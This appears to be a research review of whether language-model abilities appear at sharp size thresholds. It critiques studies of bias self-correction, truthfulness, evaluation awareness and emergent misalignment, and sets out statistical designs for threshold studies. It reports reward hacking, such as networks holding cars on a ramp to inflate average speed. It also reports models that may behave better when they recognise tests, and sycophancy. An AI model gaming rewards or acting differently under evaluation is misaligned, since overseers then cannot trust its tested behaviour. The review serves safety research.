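- **Pronouns:** The model filled in missing pronouns in sentences about 60 occupations. The researchers measured how closely its use of female pronouns followed the real share of women in each job.
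- **Admissions:** The model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a class. The researchers compared its answers for Black and white students with identical records.

| Experiment | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Size at which the instruction starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Bias near 0 in small models, rising abruptly to about 0.20 | Bias 43% lower at 175B | About 22B |
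| Pronouns | Correlation of about 0.6 at every size | Correlation falls only at 22B and above | 22B |
| Admissions | No gap below 52B, then 15 points against Black students | 5 points in favour of Black students at 52B | 52B |

The threshold therefore differs between experiments. It falls between 13B and 22B parameters in the pronoun experiment and between 22B and 52B in the admissions experiment. The stereotype result could fit either range, because the bias score stays near zero "until models reach 22B parameters" and rises in larger ones. Ganguli and colleagues read the threshold off their graphs and report no statistical test of it. They place it at 22B in their abstract but above 22B in their introduction.

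In two of the experiments, the small models also had almost no bias without the instruction, so the instruction couldn't reduce it. The bias itself first appeared at 22B or 52B. The pronoun experiment is better evidence, because the small models had plenty of room to change and didn't.

The three largest of the eight sizes responded to the pronoun instruction. If size had no effect, the probability of this would be 1/56 for a cutoff fixed in advance, but someone who chose the cutoff after seeing the scores would find one that separated larger models from smaller ones 28% of the time. The other experiments don't provide independent support, because they used the same eight models.

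The apparent threshold also depends on the amount of RLHF. The pronoun results come from models trained for 50 RLHF steps, and the other two sets of results from models trained for 800. In the admissions experiment, the 175B model still favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps, even when told to ignore race. It treated the two groups equally after about 600 steps and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Someone who had tested it only at 50 steps would have concluded that even 175B parameters were too few for equal treatment.

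### The same ability at 3.8B

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found that some models below 22B can self-correct, though the study was designed to test why such models fail. It compared seven models from four families: GPT-2 at 355M and 774M, OLMo at 1B, Phi-3 at 3.8B, and Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. All the models from 3.8B upward improved when told to avoid bias, while the 1B model got worse. On the stereotype questions, Phi-3 outperformed the 70B Llama 2, which is 18 times larger.

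Three things differed from the earlier study:

- **Training:** Phi-3 had been through safety training, which Liu and colleagues credit for its success.
- **Scoring:** They counted an answer to a stereotype question as correct only if the model said that the answer was unknown. A small model that guesses, choosing stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers equally often, has a bias score near zero and can't improve on it. Under the new rule, the same model would score badly and could improve.
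- **Prompting:** They reused the original instructions but also tried more explicit ones. When told outright to use the pronoun "they", every model from 3.8B upward got a perfect score. This mainly tests obedience, since the instruction contains the answer.

One successful 3.8B model is enough to show that 22B is not a general minimum. However, Liu and colleagues then declare a new threshold at 3.8B, on weaker evidence than there was for 22B. The three models that failed had not been trained to follow instructions, and the two GPT-2 models couldn't produce answers in the right format. The 1B and 3.8B models differ in both size and training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

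The evidence supports the claim that larger models in the original series respond better to the instruction. The change may be sharp for pronouns, but the model size at which it occurs depends on the task and the amount of RLHF. The claim that it would recur at 22B in another model family is false.

### Reward hacking

An AI agent hacks its reward when it scores highly on the goal its designers wrote down but fails at the one they intended. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks by trial and error in four simulations: road traffic, Covid restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and measured both the flawed and true rewards across network sizes. For five of the nine, the true reward was lower in larger networks. They call four of the five cases phase transitions, meaning that behaviour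 changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply.

The number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. For a related set of tests, the researchers trained networks of different sizes and kept 10 to 23 per task, a long series by the standards of language models. But they don't report how many training runs they did at each size. Dashed lines on their graphs mark the transitions, which they describe only as places where the drop is sudden, without a statistical test.

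The related set of networks can't show whether the drops are sharp. One of the researchers labelled each network acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. A gradual decline would produce networks with intermediate scores, so leaving them out could make the decline look like a step.

The change in strategy is separate evidence, and in one traffic simulation it is convincing. A network controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway.

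Merging and refusing to merge are different strategies, so the scoring rule did not create the difference. A sudden change from one to the other is also plausible, because there may be no useful compromise.

Still, comparing a smaller network with a larger one doesn't show at what size the behavior changes, or that every run of a given size behaves alike. The chance of learning to block the ramp might rise gradually with size, as the chance of success did in some of the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues. In the Covid simulation, the strategies also differed more in degree than in kind, since the larger network imposed restrictions earlier.

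Pan and colleagues provide better causal evidence than most studies of language models do, because they varied network size within a fixed simulation, although they may not have kept the learning rate the same. Their results support the claim that larger networks can hack a flawed reward more, but not the claim that a general threshold exists, since four of the nine rewards produced no misalignment. With network size unchanged, more training lowered the true reward in the Atari game, and finer control over the cars lowered it in the traffic simulation.

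### Rejecting a smooth rise with three sizes

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models talked with a simulated user who needed emotional support, and another model graded their replies from 1 to 10. Before scoring, the researchers predicted that skill at matching the user's emotional tone would improve gradually with model size. They later declared this prediction "definitively falsified" in four model families. Their detailed analysis of the curve's shape used three released Qwen3.5 models, one each at 4B, 9B and 27B.

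Part of their evidence is that neighbouring model sizes differed greatly. They measured the difference with Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random conversation with the larger model scores higher than one with the smaller model, minus the chance that it scores lower. They treated values of 0.5 or more as a sign of emergence, and the value for the step from 4B to 9B was 0.715.

A large δ between neighbours can't refute a smooth rise, because it depends on how far apart the neighbours are. Suppose that the average score rises in a perfectly straight line against the logarithm of size, by one standard deviation of the conversation scores for each doubling. If the scores follow a bell curve, these are the results:

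| Models compared | Growth in size | Cliff's δ |
|---|---|---|
| 4B and 9B | 2.25-fold | 0.59 |
| 9B and 27B | 3-fold | 0.74 |
| 4B and 6B | 1.5-fold | 0.32 |
| 6B and 9B | 1.5-fold | 0.32 |

Both of the real gaps would count as emergence, although the line has no sudden change. Testing a 6B model as well would split the supposed jump between 4B and 9B into two steps, both below the limit.

The other evidence is that power laws fitted the three Qwen models' scores imperfectly. R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) was between 0.76 and 0.86 for most of the graded qualities. But the grades stop at 10, so a power law must eventually stop fitting. Scores of 5, 8 and 9 lie on a smooth curve that levels off near the top of the scale, and a power law fitted to them has an R² of 0.83.

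Huang and colleagues note that a broken scaling law needs at least five model sizes and that they had only three. Three sizes are also too few to rule out every smooth curve.

The researchers' own audit also found that smaller Qwen models more often included their private reasoning in replies to the user, in 72% of cases at 4B, 43% at 9B and 28% at 27B. This could lower the smaller models' grades even if their emotional skill were the same. When the researchers removed the affected conversations from a comparison of two kinds of Qwen model, the result for the largest pair reversed. The 4B model and its counterpart had only three unaffected scenarios in common, too few to analyse.

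Other researchers found an even larger step between models of the same two sizes. On *ContractBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, Qwen3.5 scored 0% at 4B and 56.6% at 9B. The base version of the 9B model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, also failed, so 9B parameters were not sufficient. *ContractBench* attributes the step to the training recipe. The result also doesn't independently confirm a threshold in emotional skill, since both studies may have tested the same 4B model, and that model may be weak.

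The Qwen results are consistent with larger models doing better, but three scores in random order would rise at both steps one time in six. Across 15 Qwen models from four generations, Huang and colleagues found that a model's score correlated more strongly with its generation (rank correlation 0.80) than with its size (0.57).

### A critical size for truthfulness

A longer series of model sizes doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of the threshold. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with scores on TruthfulQA in 63 models from 16 families. The paper describes a critical size in each family, below which truthfulness falls as reasoning improves and above which both improve together. The best-studied family, Pythia, has eight sizes from 70M to 12B, with one model at each size. Amin estimates its critical size at 3.5B, with a 95%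 interval from 2.9B to 13.4B.

The top of that interval is larger than the largest Pythia model, so the series may never reach a critical size. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight models, including two well above 3.5B, at 6.9B and 12B. If truthfulness had started to improve at those sizes, the correlation should have been noticeably weaker.

The evidence from other families is weaker. Falcon's critical size of 7B is based on only three models. If size had no effect on truthfulness, three scores would still fall and then rise by chance one time in three. The OLMo family's truthfulness score was 31.1% at both 1B and 7B, which Amin treats as independent confirmation of a prediction. But Amin had used OLMo's scores to calibrate that prediction, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

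The estimates range from 0.12B to 7B, a 60-fold difference, and the Phi and Qwen3 families show no critical size. Amin concludes that the threshold depends on architecture and training. The data support a trade-off between the two scores within Pythia, but they don't support 3.5B as a general threshold, or even as a precise one for Pythia.

### A smooth trend in evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests will make them look safer than they are. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, used it to classify 400 further prompts, and recorded the result from each model's best layer. Separation improved with size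 from 0.27B to 70B parameters. The paper describes this trend as a power law that could help forecast the behaviour of future models.

A smooth trend needs evidence just as a threshold does. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models from four families but name only ten: five Gemma 3, two Llama 3.1, two Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS. Only the Gemma series has enough models to show much about the shape of a curve. They excluded Qwen2.5 because of unusual results and suspected exposure to test data, and their appendix shows that Qwen didn't follow the trend. Larger models also usually have more layers, so using each model's best-layer score gives larger models more chances to score high by luck.

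In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied nearly the same method to more sizes per family. The main series, with one model per size, gave these results. Depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
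| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |

The AUROC rises with size in seven of the fifteen pairs of Qwen models and falls in eight, so there is no sign of a trend. In Gemma 2, it falls at both steps up in size. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of each score is about 0.024, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the low score at 7B, though the particular training run might.

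Manek does report one change that resembles a threshold. The best layer is near the output in most of the smaller models and closer to the input in larger ones. In Qwen, the change occurs between 7B and 14B. Manek calls any claim about its precise location "premature". Its sharpness is also uncertain, because the best layer can change abruptly when the scores change only slightly. If a late layer's score fell from 0.76 to 0.74 while an early layer's rose from 0.74 to 0.76, the early layer would become the best.

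The largest study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), measured behaviour instead. It tested how well 37 models from seven families, with 0.5B to 32B parameters, could classify 500 conversations as tests or real use. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, or about 0.13 over the whole range. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 at a fixed size, which equals the gain expected on that trend from a 5-fold to 270-fold increase in size.

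This is reasonable evidence that larger models do slightly better on average. However, the 37 models are not all independent training runs, and a single line fitted across model families can hide a sharper change within one family. Models with 2B parameters or fewer scored near chance, so someone could have described similar data as showing an ability that emerges above 2B.

It is also unclear what the score measures. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the score of the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of its apparent awareness had been recognition of the format, which may also explain part of the trend with size.

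### What a wrong threshold costs

The harm from putting a threshold at the wrong size depends on whether the ability is dangerous or protective.

| Error | Dangerous behaviour | Protective ability |
|---|---|---|
| Published size too large | Developers skip tests on smaller models that already misbehave | Developers leave out a safeguard that would have worked |
| Published size too small | Researchers try out remedies on models that don't yet misbehave | Developers rely on a safeguard that doesn't work yet |

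Moral self-correction reduces harmful output, so misjudging which models are capable of it can cause harm. A developer who believed the 22B threshold might never have tried instructing Phi-3 to avoid bias, which helped. Another might have relied on the same instruction in a much larger model with little RLHF, where it still left a 15-point racial gap in admissions advice.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found almost no effect in two of the smallest, at 4B and 8B parameters. The paper inferred a minimum capacity for the effect, although the correlation with size came mainly from models above 200B. Two of the three largest effects were in versions of the same DeepSeek model.

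The same paper cites an experiment with medical data in which Qwen3 32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0–9% for the 8B model. Inferring from the insecure-code results that models below 200B were safe would have been badly wrong for the medical data.

Mistakes about the shape of the curve are serious too, since tests on small models can give warning of a gradual rise but not of a jump. In the traffic simulation, tests on small networks would have shown cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues tried to catch such changes by comparing each new network's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector in their main results had an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one task.

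Even when there is no jump, extrapolating a smooth curve can give too optimistic a forecast. Canale models the effort needed to correct a fault as proportional to N^α, where N is model size. If α is above 1, the effort eventually outgrows a safety budget that increases in proportion to size. Canale proves that when the total effort is a sum of several such power laws, a fit to small models underestimates how fast it grows in large ones, because the steepest term makes up a growing share of the total as size increases.

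In a preregistered test on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, Canale estimated α at −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. The estimate for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.89, and it fell to 0.83 after Canale added two more random seeds at 72B. Canale reported the sycophancy result as undetermined, an outcome the preregistered rule allowed.

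## Which sizes and how many training runs should a study choose?

With a few extra runs, a researcher can repeat a size already tested, as Canale did at 72B, or train new sizes between or beyond the existing ones. The best choice depends on whether the study needs to show that a curve bends or to find out where it bends.

### Range, spacing and repetition

Suppose that a score has a kink at a known size, and that the tested sizes are one doubling apart with the kink in the middle. Let u be the number of doublings between a model and the kink, so that seven sizes run from u = −3 to u = 3. The broken line is then

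y = A + Bu + (d/2)|u|,

where d is the change of slope per doubling. The slope is B − d/2 below the kink and B + d/2 above it. The sizes are symmetric around the kink, so the straight part of the curve doesn't interfere with the estimate of d. Ordinary regression gives

standard error of d = 2σ/√S, with S = Σu² − (Σ|u|)²/K,

where K is the number of models and σ is the noise in one model's score, including run-to-run variation. For seven sizes, Σu² is 28 and Σ|u| is 12. S is therefore 28 − 144/7 = 7.43, and the standard error is 2σ/2.73 = 0.73σ.

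| Sizes | Spacing | Range | Standard error of slope change | Detectable change if σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One doubling | 16-fold | 1.20σ | 6.7 points per doubling |
| 7 | One doubling | 64-fold | 0.73σ | 4.1 |
| 9 | One doubling | 256-fold | 0.51σ | 2.8 |
| 13 | Half a doubling | 64-fold | 0.59σ | 3.3 |

The last column gives the slope change that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors when the noise is known. Adding one size at each end of a set of seven lowers this detectable change more than adding six sizes in between. Models far from the kink give the most information about the slopes because the two lines are farther apart there.

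A study that aims to locate the kink should choose different runs. With eight sizes, each double the last, and the kink between the fourth and fifth, the standard error of the kink's position is 1.45σ/d doublings. One extra run at each of the two sizes nearest the kink lowers this to 1.12σ/d, while one extra run at each end lowers it only to 1.40σ/d. Both choices reduce the standard error of the slope change from 0.63σ to 0.54σ, so a researcher who also wants the location should put the extra runs near the kink.

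To study a jump, the range of model sizes only has to be wide enough to include it, and most of the extra training runs should go to new sizes between the two on either side of the jump.

These figures for kinks are optimistic because they assume the researcher knew roughly where the kink was and centred the sizes on it. With seven sizes, the standard error of the slope change rises from 0.73σ to 0.84σ if the kink is at the third-smallest size, and to 1.37σ if it is at the second-smallest. Searching for the kink also raises the cut-off for statistical significance.

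### Designs for telling two curves apart

Statisticians have a theory of where to place observations. *Optimal Study Design for Reducing Variances of Coefficient Estimators in Change-Point Models* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) works out when to examine patients whose mental decline may suddenly speed up. If researchers already know when the change happens, they can estimate the change in the rate of decline most precisely by holding half of the visits at that moment and the rest at the beginning and end of the study. If the change happens in the middle of the study, each end gets a quarter of the visits.

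For model sizes, this would mean training at only three, which would be a mistake. A parabola passes through any three points, so the results couldn't show whether the curve has a kink or a smooth bend.

In 1975, Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a criterion for experiments that have to choose between two curves. The researcher assumes that one curve is true and fits the rival to it as closely as possible. The best design is the one that leaves the largest remaining misfit:

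maximise, over the choice of sizes, the minimum over θ of Σ nᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ, θ))².

Here f is the curve assumed to be true, g is the rival curve with adjustable constants θ, and nᵢ is the number of runs at size xᵢ. Statisticians call the result a T-optimal design. According to *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012), such designs are hard to find except in very simple cases.

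A kink is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that it lies at 8B, the sizes can range from 1B to 64B, and the budget allows sixteen runs:

| Size | Runs if the rival is a straight line | Runs if the rival is a parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 0 | 4 |
| 8B | 8 | 6 |
| 23B | 0 | 4 |
| 64B | 4 | 1 |
| Detectable slope change per doubling | 0.93σ | 3.7σ |

The first design is the same as Xing's. The second puts most runs at the kink and halfway to each end, because the closest parabola lies on one side of the kinked curve at the kink and on the other side at the halfway points. Even so, the parabola differs from the kinked curve by only 3d/16 at each of the five sizes, while the closest straight line differs from it by 3d/4 at each of its three. Because the difference is four times smaller, ruling out the parabola takes sixteen times as many runs for the same slope change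 and noise. Most of the runs needed to support a threshold claim therefore go to ruling out smooth bends, and a study that only rejects a straight line leaves those runs out.

These designs depend on a guess about where the kink is. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) notes that they can be very sensitive to a wrong guess. In simulations by Xing and colleagues, designs built on a good guess usually beat equal spacing. Equal spacing usually did better when the guess was narrow but slightly off and the true change was in the middle of the study.

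Equal spacing is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows where the threshold is. With two runs at each of seven equally spaced sizes, fourteen in all, a study could detect a slope change of 1.5σ against a straight line and 5.2σ against a parabola. The specialised designs can detect smaller changes, but they require guessing the threshold's location first.

### A two-stage design

A researcher can start with equal spacing and use the results to choose the remaining sizes:

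1. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Write down the training recipe, test questions, scoring rule and cutoff, as well as the curves and statistical test that will compare them. Then simulate the whole study, as described earlier, to check its power and its rate of false alarms.
2. **Train evenly spaced sizes on a logarithmic axis.** Models of 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 16B, 32B and 64B would do. Compare the curves.
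3. **Find the bracket.** If the 4B model fails and the 8B model passes, the bracket is 4B to 8B. If noise could have put the change in a neighbouring gap, include that gap too.
4. **Train a model at the geometric midpoint.** This is √(4 × 8), or about 5.7B. Keep the half of the bracket that contains the change, and repeat. Two halvings reduce the bracket from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.19.
5. **Repeat runs on both sides of the narrowed bracket.** Use new seeds, and don't count the runs that determined the bracket.
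6. **Confirm the result in a second family or recipe.** State beforehand which bracket the first result predicts.

The number of repeats in step 5 depends on the claim. If three new runs all fail below the bracket and three all pass above it, the probability of this split by chance is 1/20. But three passes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, using a one-sided 95% limit. Five passes out of five raise that limit to 55%. A claim that most runs fail below the bracket and most pass above it therefore needs at least five runs on each side, with all of them failing below and all of them passing above.

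The evidence-based checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, is useful for step 1. It covers how many models a study trained, at which sizes and on how much data, and whether the parameter counts leave anything out, such as the parameters that represent individual tokens. Leaving those out can make a small model's reported size much lower.

Statistical theory supports concentrating later runs around the first estimate of a jump. Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling*, studied a network whose delays jumped at a certain load. Each measurement required a compute-heavy simulation, just as each point on a size curve requires a training run. They found it best to divide the measurements equally between stages.

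The gain comes from finer spacing inside the bracket. If a researcher spaces sixteen models evenly on a log scale over a range of eight doublings, each model is 1.45 times the size of the one before. Training nine models one doubling apart and then spacing the other seven evenly inside the bracket reduces that factor to 1.09 there.

When scores are noisy, though, a researcher can narrow the search too soon. *M-estimation in multistage sampling procedures* (2014) explains that if the second stage misses the jump, the curve is flat throughout the new range and gives no information about the jump's location. Lan and colleagues recommend a second range wide enough to include the jump with very high probability. They also found that 35 to 50 observations per stage worked well, far more than most studies of language models could collect. With fewer observations, it is sensible to repeat the training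 runs at the edges of the bracket before narrowing it.

### What the runs cost

Training takes about 6ND operations, so if the amount of data (D) grows in proportion to model size (N), each doubling of size quadruples the cost. In a series of doublings, the smaller models together cost

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1/3

of the largest. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 64B model takes about 4.9 × 10²³ operations, and a series from 1B to 64B takes about 6.6 × 10²³. If every model trains on the same amount of text instead, cost is proportional to size, and the smaller models together cost almost as much as the largest.

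Which runs are worth adding depends on whether a study counts operations or runs. The table starts from seven model sizes between 1B and 64B parameters, with a kink at 8B and training data proportional to model size.

| Addition | Extra cost (one 64B run = 1) | Standard error of slope change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.73σ |
| Six sizes halfway between the others | 0.67 | 0.59σ |
| A second run at every size | 1.33 | 0.52σ |
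| One size at each end, 0.5B and 128B | 4.0 | 0.51σ |
| Three smaller sizes, 0.5B, 0.25B and 0.125B | Less than 0.001 | 0.50σ |

Repeating all seven sizes gives nearly the same precision as adding a 128B model, for a third of the compute. Adding three very small models takes almost no compute and gives slightly better precision. The small models help only if the trend below the kink is straight all the way down to 0.125B, and they provide no information about the curve above the kink.

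Locating a threshold takes more compute the closer it is to the size of the largest model. Narrowing the bracket from 4B–8B to 5.7B–6.7B takes two runs, and five new runs on each side bring the total to twelve. Together, the twelve use about 11% of the compute of one 64B run. The same work in the 32B–64B bracket would use more compute than seven 64B runs. Thresholds just below the largest model a study can train therefore take the most compute to confirm, and they are also the ones that developers of new models most need to know about.

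Another weakness of a series in which data grows with size is that either the extra parameters or the extra text could explain a new ability in the larger models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* examines the same problem in scaling laws. When every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, the effects of size and data change almost together, so a fit can hardly separate them. In experiments with about 1,900 small models, fits to series with more varied ratios predicted the loss of unseen models better in 97.3% of comparisons.

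The same paper checked 24 published sets of models, and 13 had too little variation in the ratio to meet its standard. Most of the 13 fell just short, so their fits could still be useful for models trained at similar ratios.

A direct test of a threshold between 4B and 8B is to train another 4B model on as much text as the 8B model received, which takes half the compute of the 8B run. If the new 4B model passes, the original threshold reflected the amount of data at least as much as the number of parameters. If it still fails, size is a more likely explanation, although the ability might appear with even more text.

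### Advice from scaling-law research

Advice on choosing model sizes for fitting smooth scaling laws should be applied to thresholds with care. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which analysed 485 published models, calls five models "a safe bet" and leaves open how best to space them. Five may be enough to predict a larger model's loss when the kind of curve is known, but not when its shape is in doubt.

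The same guide found that a single unusual model, such as Pythia 2.8B, can spoil a fit, and that cross-validation failed to identify such models. In a threshold study, an unusual model next to the bracket could create a false threshold or hide a real one, so the models there need repeat training runs even if the rest of the series doesn't.

More recent methods choose the runs one at a time. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a few cheap runs and find several curves that fit them. They choose the next run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about large models, relative to its cost. Across eight collections of experiments, this method often predicted large models about as well as fitting all the data, for about 10% of the training cost.

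Fits to the half of the available runs that used the least compute predicted the large models poorly, with an average R² of 0.32, compared with 0.61 for the half that used the most and 0.79 for the runs that the method chose. At the start of a threshold study, any abrupt change is often neither visible in the early runs nor allowed for by the assumed curves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less reliable in that case.

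Lee and colleagues made a similar assumption when they trained a network to extend scaling curves. The artificial curves they trained it on could contain breaks, but a curve still falling where its visible part ended had none after that point. They considered unexpected later breaks too hard to predict. Such a method can help choose sizes for a smooth forecast, but a confident forecast doesn't rule out a threshold beyond the tested range.

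Planned series are possible in interpretability research too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of model over a thousandfold range of computation. Two of the four had a component that expresses predictions in terms of concepts people can understand. Fits to the small models predicted an 8B model's loss to within 0.11 and closely predicted three of its four interpretability scores. Threshold studies could test their curves in the same way.

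### Using models that already exist

Most researchers can't train billion-parameter models and have to use model series that developers have released. The gaps between sizes in these series limit how precisely researchers can locate a threshold.

| Series | Sizes | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 2.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 3-fold |
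| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 4.5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 5.4-fold |

With these eight Pythia models, the standard error for a kink at 1B would be 0.54σ, which is between the figures for seven and nine evenly spaced sizes. Pythia is therefore enough to detect a fairly large change of slope, but it has only one widely used model at each of the larger sizes.

Researchers can still use a released series with care. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B copy sequences. They searched each model for the circuit, meaning the internal connections responsible for copying, and repeated each search three times. They also built small models with a known difference to check that their tests could detect it, and reported the smallest effects that the main study could reliably find. The repeated searches measure how much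 the search method's results vary, but not how much results would vary across new training runs.

A study can analyse several families together by giving each family its own overall level and testing for a change that all of them share. If three independent families each have five sizes, and only the two largest pass in each, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000, which is strong evidence that size has an effect within families.

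Combining model families helps much less with locating the threshold, because developers tend to release similar sizes. Suppose the threshold lies between 2.8B and 6.9B in Pythia and between 3B and 7B in Qwen2.5. Even if both families had exactly the same threshold, combining them would narrow the range only to 3B–6.9B. The analysis should also test whether the families share a threshold before assuming that they do.

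Results borrowed from one model family can predict another badly, even when the curves are smooth. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* took the effect of model size from other work and used checkpoints from a 1B model to predict the loss of OLMo 7B to within 1%. When it used a 13B model from Meta's OPT series to predict the 175B model, the error was 25%.

Checkpoints provide many more points along a curve, though not more training runs. The guide recommends discarding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training, because including them often made its predictions worse.

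### Bringing a threshold within reach

Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal an ability in models that are too small to show it otherwise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when larger models would start to succeed at a task. Their horizontal axis was pre-training loss, L, and they described accuracy as a kink:

accuracy = B + A × max(0, E − L).

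Accuracy stays at B until the loss falls below E, and then rises. Fine-tuning on examples of the task moved this kink to higher losses, which means weaker models, and more examples moved it further. The prediction worked as follows:

1. Take checkpoints from a 3B model, which cover a range of losses.
2. Fine-tune them on different amounts of data from the task.
3. Fit a curve for how E changes with the number of examples, D: E = k(log D)^α + C.
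4. Extend that curve back to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

On four tasks, the researchers compared the predictions with the results of 7B and 13B models from the same series. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss. They then left out the later 3B checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less computation on MMLU and 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times less on a test of grammar and 1.9 times less on a test of common sense. If data grows in proportion to size, 4.3 times more computation corresponds to a model about twice as large.

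The standard for success was quite loose, since the Chinchilla formula gives the same difference in loss, about 0.1, between a 3B model and a 13B model trained on the same text. Many of the errors were much smaller, though. The method assumes that a kink exists and estimates its position, so an accurate prediction isn't evidence against a smooth bend. All the fitted checkpoints in each series came from one 3B run, and the kink might have appeared elsewhere with another seed.

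A comparison of two versions of the series gives reason for caution about treating size as the cause of a threshold. Snell and colleagues report that the versions differed only in their training text, yet the second began to succeed at a higher loss on both tasks they compared. They measured loss on the same held-out text for both versions. Using fine-tuned 3B models, they correctly predicted which version would succeed first on MMLU. A researcher could use the same approach to check whether a new recipe is likely to move a threshold before training the large models.

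They also applied the method to a hard programming test on which Llama 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B all scored close to zero. It predicted that the ability would appear at about 325B parameters, with a 90% interval from 250B to 500B, if Meta kept scaling up the same recipe. Llama 2 stops at 70B, so they had no larger model to check this on. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already partly present or speeds up a change that would otherwise need a larger model.
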